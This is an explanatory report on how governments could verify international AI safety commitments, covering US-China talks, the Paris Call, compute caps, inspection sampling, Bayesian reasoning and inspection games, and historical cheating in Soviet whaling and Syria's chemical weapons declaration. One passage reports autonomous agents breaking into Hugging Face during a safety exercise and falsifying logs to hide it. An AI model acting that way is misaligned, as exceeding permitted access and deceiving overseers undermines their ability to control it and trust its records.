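# Verifying States' AI Safety Commitments and the Limits of Self-Reporting

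## State commitments on AI safety and the problem of checking them

International commitments on AI safety are promises that governments make to one another about how they, or the companies on their territory, will develop and use advanced artificial intelligence. Some call for restraint, such as keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and others call for openness, such as warning another country when an AI system has caused serious harm. As of December 2026, almost none of them includes a way for one government to check whether another has kept its promises.

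Verification is the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party keeps an agreed rule. It can begin with a declaration, a state's own statement about its activities, sites or stocks, and go on to laboratory tests, visits by inspectors, or satellite observation, which needs nobody's permission. Arms control has used all of these for decades. Some governments have organised cheating on arms control agreements themselves, as governments have also done in sport and whaling, and state-organised concealment can defeat checks that work well enough against a dishonest company. AI adds a complication because private companies build most of the leading systems, and a government may not know what they are doing.

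### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that this was not a formal agreement. Each side had its own reasons for the policy, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. They negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, and set up no checks. Any serious check would have to examine the procedures and software of nuclear command, which are among the things nuclear powers guard most closely. The lack of checks is tolerable here because a government has little reason to break a rule it would have followed alone. It would have more reason to break a rule that could make it lose its lead over a rival.

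Earlier AI talks between the two countries had gone badly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts to Geneva in May 2024, China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion turned to trade grievances. The two governments agreed to start again after a summit in Beijing in May 2026. They held a first session in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

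At a summit in Washington that ended on 26 September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to hold a regular US-China AI Dialogue on risks and benefits. This wording comes from the Chinese foreign ministry, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House version is similar but uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI. Neither leader agreed to limit AI development. Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

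The usefulness of the incident channel depends on details that neither government has made public. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for notifying each other, and probably technical staff to handle the reports. Even then, each government would choose what to disclose, so a lack of reports could mean either that no incident had occurred or that one had not been disclosed.

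The November talks produced less in writing than the September ones. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carries a 10 November speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the dialogue for Washington, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

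Bessent went further on television the next day, saying both sides agree that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being ...", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks contains such an agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so the public evidence for it is one minister's description. That description does not specify whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, a question raised in Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Another session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but neither government appears to have announced a result by early December.

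The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, is longer and more specific. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The fullest account of its terms is ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which draws on a communiqué from the French presidency. Developers of advanced models commit to publishing known capabilities, limitations and risks, letting qualified independent experts evaluate their systems, and building in a way to shut them down. Signatories will put the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a common public repository and strengthen early warning of serious incidents. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

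Independent evaluation is a real check on companies, and no other recent promise includes it so plainly. But evaluating a model from Mistral reveals very little about whether the French government is keeping its own commitments. The communiqué also sets no timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed. Most of the world's leading developers therefore either have not signed or operate under governments that have not.

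On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked all member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). Speaking at a summit in Barbados, he suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (Head Topics, *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*). His request is not binding, and he leaves office at the end of the year. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and an annual global dialogue, which the General Assembly established in August 2025 (dpa-AFX, *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI*, 2026). Their work is limited to assessment and discussion and does not include inspections.

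The Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024, and Canada was among its early signatories, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Canada signs Council of Europe AI convention to address global risks*. Article 24 of the treaty requires each party to report periodically, but on its own conduct. In February 2025 some sixty governments and organisations, including China, signed a statement at a summit in Paris in favour of AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The United States and Britain declined to sign, as BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation* reports. It is hard to think of evidence that would prove a signatory had breached terms this general.

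### Chips, training runs and why checks start with hardware

None of these promises limits computer hardware, yet most proposals for verifying AI agreements begin with hardware because of how advanced models are made. An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. A developer produces them in a training run, a computation that processes enormous amounts of text or other data and gradually adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition. The largest runs need thousands of specialised chips working together in a data centre, a building that supplies them with electricity, cooling and fast connections.

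A rough calculation shows the scale. Nvidia's H100, a chip that serves as a common yardstick, performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. Ten thousand of them running for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, would deliver

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

A developer with only a hundred such chips would need nearly 25 years for the same run. Extra time can therefore make up for only a small shortage of chips if the model is to be useful when it is finished. Each chip also draws up to about 700 watts, so ten thousand need up to about 7 megawatts, excluding cooling.

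Inspectors can track computing power much more easily than the other ingredients of AI, because chips are physical objects that come from a small number of factories, and a building full of them needs a large power supply. By contrast, a few storage drives can hold a model's weights, and someone can memorise a new training method. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 article on how Australia might contribute to verification, therefore gives the example of an agreement to cap the computing power that anyone uses to train a new model. Checks on data centres could then confirm that nobody had exceeded the cap.

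Hardware is only a proxy for what governments care about. FLOP measure the computation used to train a model, and better methods produce more capable models from the same computation, so a cap that is tight this year will be looser next year. A chip count can show that a large training run probably took place, and therefore that there is probably a model to ask further questions about, but it can't show whether a developer tested the model or whether an officer approved a strike.

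### From a vague promise to a checkable claim

Testing before release is a useful example because governments already talk about it. Bessent expected only an exchange of best practices, but Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), a commentary on where the US-China talks should go next, proposes discussing what developers must do before they release a system. If the two governments each promised that their developers would "test advanced models before release", nobody could yet say what would count as breaking the promise.

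A commitment to test advanced AI models before release needs a definition of "advanced", and the obvious candidate is a threshold based on the size of the training run. "Release" is harder to define. MacCarthy and Schonander describe how, in the summer of 2026, the US government allowed Anthropic to offer its model Claude Fable 5 generally but restricted the more capable Mythos 5 to approved US users. A government keen to avoid testing would say that Mythos 5 had not been released. The Paris Call's signatories name subjects for evaluation, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons and loss of control, but somebody still has to decide the tasks, the tools that the model may use and the result that counts as dangerous. Testing also needs a deadline early enough before launch to leave time to act on the results.

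Last comes the evidence. A press release in which a developer reports successful testing shows that the developer wrote a press release. Full results are better, provided that they belong to the right model, and there is a simple technique for that: software can compute a short fingerprint from the file of weights, which changes if anyone alters the file. With all of this filled in, the promise might read as follows (the numbers are only illustrative):

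> The developer of any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP completes the agreed cyber and biological tests at least 30 days before anyone outside the company uses the model, and gives the inspectorate the full results and a fingerprint of the tested weights.

An inspectorate, the body that carries out checks for the parties, could show this to be false by finding a large training run with no test report, an outside user on day 20, or a fingerprint that does not match the model on sale. But the precise threshold lets a developer stop just short of 10^26 FLOP, and a dangerous model below that line breaks no rule. The drafting also does nothing to make the evidence honest, a problem that depends heavily on who is under suspicion.

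### When the party under suspicion is a state

It is difficult for a company to hide an untested model. Its electricity supplier keeps records, customs officers know what chips it imported, a regulator can demand documents, a court can compel testimony, and the law gives some protection to an employee who talks. The company controls none of these people, and an individual who cheats is in an even weaker position.

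A government may control every source of evidence about its own compliance. It issues the import records and licences, grants or refuses inspectors' visas, and can imprison witnesses. It also owns the laboratories that might run the tests, or decides who may operate them. Five documents that agree are strong evidence against a company, because five independent bodies would have had to make the same mistake. But if one ministry can instruct all five bodies, the documents may be no stronger as evidence than a single one.

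A state can also shut outsiders out without forging anything. MacCarthy and Schonander report that on 12 June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic an export-control order restricting foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models, and the company withdrew Fable from public availability. The order had nothing to do with evading a check, but it shows how quickly a government can close a model to foreigners, and such a restriction would also apply to foreign evaluators.

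States can be involved in violations to different degrees. In the clearest case, a government breaks its own commitment, for example by training a model above an agreed cap in a military data centre or by ordering a company to do so. Officials then have a strong incentive to distort the records, so convincing evidence has to come from sources they do not control.

A government may also shield a company that broke the rule on its own initiative. It might value the company's lead or tax payments, or want to avoid embarrassment. The Lowy Institute article raises a milder version of this concern, warning that a country with leading laboratories could go easy on them as a verifier. In these cases the company holds the incriminating evidence, and the state helps by delaying inspectors, for example by issuing a visa late or suddenly claiming that the relevant files are secret.

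A government may also not know about an incident. Triolo's point about domestic reporting rules applies here, because a ministry that receives no reports can sincerely declare that there were no incidents. Sometimes the company will not know either. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The remedy for this kind of ignorance is better law and more technical staff at home, and accusing the government of cheating would probably make both harder to get.

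The three cases can look identical from abroad at first, since each may begin with a missing report. The government's response to questions is more informative. A government that did not know has good reason to open the company to inspection and find out what happened, while one with something to protect will tend to stall. This evidence is far from conclusive, because honest governments also refuse access to protect military or commercial secrets, and a guilty one can plead ignorance and blame a company. An agreement can weaken that excuse by making each state answerable for every developer on its territory, whether or not it knew what the developer was doing.

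## How much a clean result should reassure

When inspectors find nothing wrong, the state may have kept its promises, or the inspectors may have missed a violation. How much a clean report should lower suspicion depends mainly on the detection probability, the chance that a check reveals a violation if there is one. A clean report is good evidence of honesty if the inspectors would catch a violation nine times in ten, but almost worthless if they would catch it only one time in ten. Arms control specialists have worked on this arithmetic since the early 1960s, and nearly all of it applies to AI.

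### Sampling from a state's list

Suppose a state declares 10,000 AI chips, with a serial number and location for each. Inspectors don't have time to examine them all, so they pick some at random and compare them with the declaration. Let N be the number of chips on the list, d the number with false entries and n the number that the inspectors examine. Any one false item escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so all d of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. If the inspectors will accept a chance b of missing every false item, they set that expression equal to b and solve for n:

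n ≈ N(1 − b^(1/d)).

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses this formula to plan its inspections. The formula is approximate because it ignores how each pick slightly changes the odds for the remaining items. Krieger and Burr compare it with the exact calculation in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*.

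To have only a 5% chance of missing every false entry in a list of 10,000 chips, inspectors need to examine about 295 chips if 100 entries are false, about 2,590 if ten are false, and 9,500 if only one is. The length of the list matters much less than the share of it that is false. When one entry in a hundred is false, inspectors need to sample only about 300 items from a list of a million.

These figures assume that inspectors recognise a false item once they examine it. If they recognise only half of them, the sample of 295 has a 77% chance of exposing at least one of the 100 false entries, down from 95%. A state can work to lower the chance of detection, and the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms lists ways of doing so with nuclear material: borrowing material from another facility while the inspectors are present, substituting dummy fuel assemblies, or falsifying the records. Dresher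 (1962) warned in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, one of the earliest mathematical studies of the subject, that a state might tamper with the whole collection of items from which inspectors draw their sample.

Inspections under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, illustrate the limits of a small sample. *Verification After the New START Treaty* (Smith 2020), a critique by a former Senate intelligence committee staff member, points out that ten warhead inspections a year covered only 2–3% of the force. Because each missile could carry a different number of warheads, finding one with more than Russia had declared would not prove that the total exceeded 1,550. Smith adds that a clean sample could not prove compliance either.

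Smith's remedy for the first problem is to treat any mismatch between declaration and inspection as a violation in itself. The second objection is logically correct but understates how much evidence clean inspections provide. Over ten years the inspections would cover 20–30% of the force. If 40 missiles had carried undeclared warheads throughout, and the inspectors had examined a random quarter of all missiles, the probability of missing all 40 would be 0.75^40, or about one in 100,000. A clean record would therefore be strong evidence against cheating on that scale, provided that the missiles were really chosen at random and Russia could not correct a missile's load before the inspectors reached it.

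Sampling from a state's own list cannot detect anything the state left off it, however large the sample. If the state in the example has another 2,000 chips in a building it never declared, inspectors could examine all 10,000 declared chips without finding any of the undeclared ones. Smith describes how two earlier treaties with Moscow dealt with this problem. American inspectors kept a permanent watch at the gates of a declared missile factory and counted what came out, while the United States used satellites and other national technical means to look for secret production elsewhere. An AI agreement would similarly need some people to check declared data centres and others to search for undeclared ones.

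### From a clean check to a judgement of the state

After a clean check, a government wants to know how likely it is that the other state is cheating. That depends on both the probability that the check would have detected cheating and how suspicious the government was beforehand.

It helps to imagine 1,000 states in the same position, 200 of which are cheating, so that suspicion starts at 20%. A check with a detection probability of 50% exposes 100 of the cheats and misses the other 100. If it never raises false alarms, the 800 honest states also come back clean. Of the 900 clean results, 100 belong to cheats, so suspicion of any one state with a clean result should now stand at about 11%. In general, with prior suspicion s and detection probability p,

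suspicion after a clean check = s(1 − p) / [s(1 − p) + (1 − s)].

This is a case of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It gives these results:

| Suspicion before | After a clean check with p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 18.4% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 33.3% | 9.1% |

If inspectors have no chance of detecting a violation (p is zero), a clean report should not change the level of suspicion. For example, if they sample only from the list of declared sites and the violation is at an undeclared one, even ten years of clean reports provide no reassurance. Smith writes that Russia appears to have complied with New START, but "we've never found anything successfully hidden".

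O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, argues that using prior suspicion is not mere prejudice, since the suspicion can rest on experience of the other side's aims and political culture. Two analysts who start from different views may reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence without either making a mistake. There is almost no such experience with AI agreements, so early estimates of s will be largely guesswork, and the United States and China will probably guess differently about each other.

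The same rule applies when a check raises an alarm. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 states (5%) are cheating, and that the check catches 90% of cheats but also flags 10% of honest states. It would flag 45 cheats and 95 honest states. Only 32% of the flagged states would be cheating, so a government that accused all of them would be wrong about two times in three. How governments should act on such an alarm is partly a political matter.

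The IAEA generally sets the chance of a false alarm at a low figure such as 1% in its statistical tests of nuclear accounts. In the example, that would raise the chance that an alarm is genuine to 83%. But the agency runs many tests, and an honest state facing 100 independent tests at 1% still has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

O'Neill objects to rating a verification system by its detection probability alone. In 1979 US Defense Secretary Harold Brown described a scale on which the intelligence community rated a 90–100% chance of detecting violations as "high confidence" and 10–50% as "low". O'Neill observes that an agency could get a perfect score on this measure by declaring a violation every time, however weak the evidence. A sound rating needs both the detection probability and the false alarm rate.

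O'Neill also shows that a better system can leave a government less sure what an alarm means. In an illustrative case, an old system catches 80% of violations and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no violation. If the government thinks a state is 30% likely to cheat, an alarm raises that figure to 77%. A new system catches 95% of violations with a 5% false alarm rate, and because cheating has become riskier, the state is now only 3% likely to try it. An alarm then means a 37% chance of a violation, which leaves the government less certain because 37% is closer to 50% than 77% is. The government is still much safer, because the state is far less likely to cheat. O'Neill concludes that negotiators should not treat low ambiguity as a goal in itself.

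### Several checks and one ministry

Governments rarely have to rely on a single check. Three independent checks that each have a 50% chance of detecting a violation have an 87.5% chance of catching it together (1 − 0.5³). Three clean results would reduce a suspicion of 20% to about 3%. But using more checks also raises the risk of accusing an honest state. If each check has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm across all three is 27%.

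Multiplying the three figures is valid only if the checks are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the others more likely to fail. Customs records, electricity records and interviews with engineers may be nearly independent when the suspect is a company, but not when one ministry controls all three.

Suppose there is an even chance that the ministry has prepared all three channels in advance, so that none of them will show anything, and that otherwise they work as before. The combined detection probability is then 0.5 × 87.5%, or about 44%, and three clean results reduce a suspicion of 20% only to about 12%. Adding more channels under the same ministry would never raise the detection probability above 50%, because half the time none of them would work. Adding one check that the ministry cannot influence, with a 50% chance of success, would raise it from 44% to 72%.

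This is the main reason arms control has relied so much on satellites. Defense Secretary Robert Gates told senators in 2010 that the United States would have "an independent method of gathering information" to help validate Russia's declarations under New START. DeSutter (2010), in *Verification and the New START Treaty*, replied that American satellites were no longer adequate for this and that the treaty allowed Russia to conceal activities at its missile bases. DeSutter, formerly the State Department's senior verification official, opposed the treaty, but her objection is a fair reminder that independence does not guarantee a high detection probability, since a satellite that Russia has no control over can still miss what is under a roof.

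### When the risk of detection deters

Verification can succeed without finding a violation if the risk of exposure deters a state from cheating. Economists and mathematicians study this with inspection games. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines these as mathematical models in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation that it may have an interest in breaking.

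In the simplest game, a state that complies gains and loses nothing. If it cheats, it gains g when the inspectors miss the violation and loses c when they catch it. With detection probability p, cheating is worth (1 − p)g − pc on average. That is less than zero, and a calculating state therefore complies, when

p > g / (g + c).

If the penalty for being caught equals the gain from an undetected violation, inspectors need a detection probability above 50% to deter a violation. They need more than 90% if the gain is nine times the penalty, but only more than 20% if the penalty is four times the gain. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for arms control agreements.

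The penalty matters as much as the quality of the check. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh the gains. Those consequences include hostile world opinion, a political reaction from the injured country, military steps to restore the earlier balance, and measures that go beyond restoring it. Recent AI commitments have no such agreed consequences. If exposure would bring a government nothing worse than brief embarrassment, while a more capable model would give it a lasting military advantage, almost no achievable probability of detection would deter it.

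The inspection-game literature adds to this simple condition an account of how both sides behave over time. If everyone is sure that a state will comply, checking it brings the inspectors only expense and occasional false alarms, so they would rather stop. Once they stop, cheating becomes worthwhile for the state again. Avenhaus shows that in a game with false alarms, steady compliance is therefore not a stable outcome if the inspectors can decide each time whether to check. It becomes stable if they credibly announce in advance that they will always check and what rate of false alarms they will accept. This is an argument for writing inspections and their funding into the agreement, so that nobody can quietly drop them after a few uneventful years.

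A second result concerns timing, which matters because a state can usually see when inspectors have come and gone. Dresher studied an inspectorate with fewer inspections than periods in which to use them. In a small example, the inspectorate has one inspection to use in two months, and the state loses 1 if it is caught in a violation and gains 1 if it gets away with one.

If the inspectorate tosses a coin to choose the month, the state does best to wait. Half the time it will see the inspectors come in the first month and can cheat safely in the second, and otherwise it stays honest, so its average gain is 1/2. The inspectorate does better to inspect in the first month with a probability of only 1/3. A state that cheats in the first month then succeeds two times in three and is caught once in three, for an average gain of 1/3. If it waits, it can cheat safely in the second month only one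 time in three, so its average gain is again 1/3. Holding the inspection back helps because an unused inspection still deters the state. Even under this plan, which is the inspectorate's best, the state gains on average by cheating, so at these stakes one inspection in two months is too few.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extends Dresher's game to a state that may cheat several times for different rewards, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last theft completes a bomb. The best inspection plan turns out to depend only on how many periods and inspections remain. That is convenient, because inspectors cannot know how many violations they have already missed. If they can commit themselves publicly to the random plan, the state behaves legally for as long as any inspections remain. An inspectorate with an annual quota that everyone can count should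 therefore be careful about using it up by September.

Avenhaus also tests the theory on ticket inspections in Munich, where the deterrence condition simplifies to a chance of being checked equal to the fare divided by the fine. The real figures roughly matched this, yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus gives one possible reason: habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could start work. A government that issues an inspection team's visas has much more warning than those passengers did.

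These models describe a government that weighs its options and decides whether to cheat. Many governments comply for other reasons, and the textbook chapter *Inspector Leadership* acknowledges that inspected parties act legally in the vast majority of cases. The fear of exposure also cannot deter a ministry that does not know a company on its territory has broken the rule, although it may give the ministry a reason to find out.

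### How much must inspectors detect, and how soon?

Inspectors cannot look equally hard for every possible violation, so they need to decide which ones matter. For nuclear material, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount with which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

This quantity determines d in the sampling formula. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers with half a kilogram of plutonium in each. A state would have to empty 16 of them to obtain 8 kg, so inspectors can plan for 16 false containers rather than one. The IAEA commonly works with detection probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on how much effort a case warrants. In this example, those probabilities would require samples of 14, 43 and 135 containers. If each container held 2 kg, a state would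 need to empty only four, and the sample needed for a 90% chance of detection would rise to 438.

The IAEA bases its timeliness goals on "conversion time", which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal components for a bomb if it had already built and tested everything else. The IAEA estimates this at 7–10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. The time allowed can be longer if the IAEA has concluded that the state has no undeclared nuclear materials or activities.

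The American standard of "effective verification" also considers both the size of a violation and how soon it is detected, but leaves more to judgement. O'Neill reports that the Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations wanted verification to allow a timely response to any militarily significant cheating. The Reagan administration put more weight on strict compliance with every provision and on unambiguous evidence. O'Neill considers this a mistake because it shifted attention from the consequences of a violation to how certain the inspecting government felt. In her testimony on New START, Gottemoeller (2010), the chief US negotiator, returned to something close to the older standard by judging verification on whether the United States could detect significant cheating well before it threatened national security.

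Under DeSutter's version of the standard, verifiability also depends on the other party's record, the harm a violation would do and how hard it would be to deny the violator its benefits. The same treaty might therefore be effectively verifiable with Britain but not with North Korea. This fits the arithmetic above, since the party's record affects s and the response to a violation affects c. Calling a treaty "effectively verifiable" is then partly a political judgement about another government, and two informed people can disagree about it even if they agree on the facts about the inspections.

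AI has no settled equivalent of the significant quantity. A limit on the FLOP used in a training run is the nearest candidate, but unlike a figure based on the physics of plutonium, it would need regular revision.

At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 100,000 H100 chips would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. A state that legally owns those chips could therefore comply fully and still be about a month from having such a model, not counting the work needed to prepare the run and make the result usable. This is similar to the shortest conversion time for plutonium in used fuel. Smith raises a related worry about New START, which allowed Russia to keep spare warheads that it could load onto its missiles quickly in a crisis.

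An inspectorate that visits every 90 days on a fixed schedule could miss a 29-day run completely. If its visits came at random times but averaged one every 90 days, the chance of at least one visit during the run would be about 28%. A 90% chance of catching the run would require random visits averaging about one every 13 days, and inspectors who could always recognise a forbidden run. For runs this short, instruments that record continuously make more sense than occasional visits.

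After inspectors detect a possible violation, experts still have to rule out a false alarm, governments have to agree on what happened, and somebody has to act. If those steps take three weeks, inspectors must find a 29-day training run in its first eight days for it to be stopped. Once the run is complete, the state can copy the weights onto a few drives, and inspectors can't be sure of recovering every copy.

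Late detection may still deter. In one of Avenhaus's models, inspectors are certain to discover any violation at the end of the year, and the state gains more the longer the violation goes undetected. If the penalty exceeds what the state could gain in a whole year, the state complies even without inspections during the year. For AI, this works only if the penalty still hurts after the state has its AI model. A government that expected the model to give it a decisive advantage might reasonably expect to escape punishment.

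A cap on training runs creates a further difficulty because a run breaks the cap only when it passes the limit. In the example, a run planned for 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would be legal for its first 29 days. Inspectors who waited for a breach would have only six days to find it and persuade governments to act before the run finished. They would have much longer if the agreement also required states to declare every large run and its planned size before the run began, since an undeclared large run would then be a violation from its first day.

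## What a state's own reports can and cannot show

A rule requiring states to declare large training runs in advance depends on self-reporting, as most international agreements do. Governments know more about their own activities than any outsider, and reading a report costs far less than sending inspectors. But a government that intends to cheat also writes its own report. The report's value depends on who produced the figures and what others can compare them with.

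### From the logbook to the signature

The figures in a state's report usually come from logs kept by the people who do the regulated work, such as the crew of a whaling ship or the operators of a nuclear reactor. A ministry collects the logs, adds them up, signs the result and sends it to an international office. Anyone involved at any of these steps may have a reason to change a number. The signature establishes who must answer for a false report, but it is not evidence that the figures are true.

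What the international office can do next varies widely:

| Report | Who produced it | What the recipients could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet whale catches, 1948–1971 | State-owned fleets and their ministry | Trade figures and whale biology, but no independent inspections |
| North Korea's nuclear declaration, 1992 | The government | Samples of nuclear material, site visits and foreign intelligence |
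| Syria's chemical weapons declaration, 2013 | The government | Samples, interviews and site visits, with Syrian officials present |
| Yearly reports on biological activities | Each government | Whatever other governments happen to know, since no international body checks them |

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the agreement covers. A state that lists ten sites accurately and omits an eleventh has made a correct but incomplete declaration.

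### Soviet whaling

In 1946 fifteen countries, including the Soviet Union, signed a convention to regulate whaling. Whalers had to respect catch limits and protected species, and to report the number, species, sex, length and location of their catches to a central statistics bureau. From 1948 the Soviet fleets largely ignored these rules for about three decades. Ivashchenko and Clapham (2014), in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, estimate that Soviet whalers killed 534,119 whales in all and that their government left 178,726 of them out of its reports. The Antarctic figures show where most of the falsification lay:

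| Antarctic catch, 1946–86 | Reported | Actual | Reported as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern right whales | 4 | 3,368 | 0.1% |
| Humpback whales | 2,710 | 48,721 | 6% |
| Blue and pygmy blue whales | 3,651 | 13,035 | 28% |
| Sperm whales | 74,834 | 116,147 | 64% |
| Fin whales | 52,931 | 44,960 | 118% |
| All species | 185,778 | 338,336 | 55% |

The reported total was a little over half the true one, but the humpback figure was almost worthless. The fleets also reported about 8,000 fin whales they never caught. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) describes over-reporting legal species as a way to make the totals credible. The later article is less definite about the motive and suggests that officials may have needed the number of whales to match the amount of oil and meat.

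The Soviet whaling fleets belonged to the state, and planners in Moscow set their production targets. A crew that met its target earned a 25% bonus, and one that beat it by 20% earned 60%. Soviet inspectors were on board most of the time, but Ivashchenko and colleagues found from interviews and formerly secret industry reports that, with occasional exceptions, the inspectors helped the fleets meet their targets and ignored catches they knew were illegal. One inspector, the biologist Dmitriy Tormosov, kept more than 57,000 true catch records. An inspector who objected could complain only to the government that had set the targets.

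The false data also misled the countries that relied on them. In the North Pacific, the Soviet fleets killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported them as males. The International Whaling Commission, which sets the rules under the convention, concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage whalers to catch the smaller females, which the Soviet fleets had already severely depleted.

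Foreigners on board made a difference. Norwegians were aboard the factory ship *Slava* for its first two Antarctic seasons, and the illegal catches began only in the third. The Soviet Union then opposed an international observer scheme for years, until the commission introduced one in 1972. Large-scale illegal catches stopped at about that time, although a shortage of whales may partly explain this.

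Some cheating continued. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports that Soviet whalers killed at least 17 blue whales in the scheme's first year. A catcher boat with a forbidden whale radioed the factory ship, whose crew then had to distract the observer for about half an hour while they cut up the carcass. *What's the catch?* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2015) notes that a single observer could not stay on deck 24 hours a day, and that some observers colluded with the crew. *Implications of SC/61/IA 20*, a paper by Brownell, Ivashchenko and colleagues for the commission's scientists, questions the general assumption that the scheme ended illegal Soviet whaling.

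The full figures came out only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In November 1993 Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to President Boris Yeltsin, disclosed the campaign to a conference of marine mammal specialists. Researchers could then reconstruct most of the catches because the industry had kept accurate records for its own administrators and biologists. A government that hides a large programme still needs true figures to manage it. Such records are valuable evidence, but foreign scientists had to wait 45 years for these. According to Ivashchenko and Clapham, many people at the commission had known that the Soviet Union was cheating, but probably not how much.

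### Syria's chemical weapons declaration

Syria faced a much more determined inspectorate. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people. The convention obliges members to declare and destroy their chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they do. According to OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), Syria declared 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Inspectors had verified the destruction of all the declared chemicals by January 2016 and of all the facilities by July 2018.

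The OPCW had doubted Syria's chemical weapons declaration since early 2014, when it set up a special team to examine it. By September 2023, the team's questions had led Syria to submit 17 amendments. These added a production facility, four research facilities, research on five more chemical warfare agents and several thousand munitions. OPCW (2024) reported 20 amendments a year later.

Poor record-keeping might explain one or two corrections, particularly in a country at war, but it is much harder to explain twenty that way when the additions included thousands of munitions. The inspectors had very little to work from because Syria often told them that original documents did not exist or that it could not obtain them. Syrian officials attended every interview and sample collection, and received copies of all recordings and results. Weapons scientists therefore had to answer questions in front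 of the government, which could see what the inspectors had learned before deciding what to admit next. From April 2021 Syria blocked further rounds of consultations by refusing a visa to the team's lead technical expert.

Chemical analysis was harder for Syria to control. Al-Bab (2020), a website on Middle Eastern politics, reports that after almost three years of sampling and discussion, Syria had not adequately explained the presence of four chemical agents. Samples from 2020 and 2023 later pointed to undeclared production at two of the declared sites.

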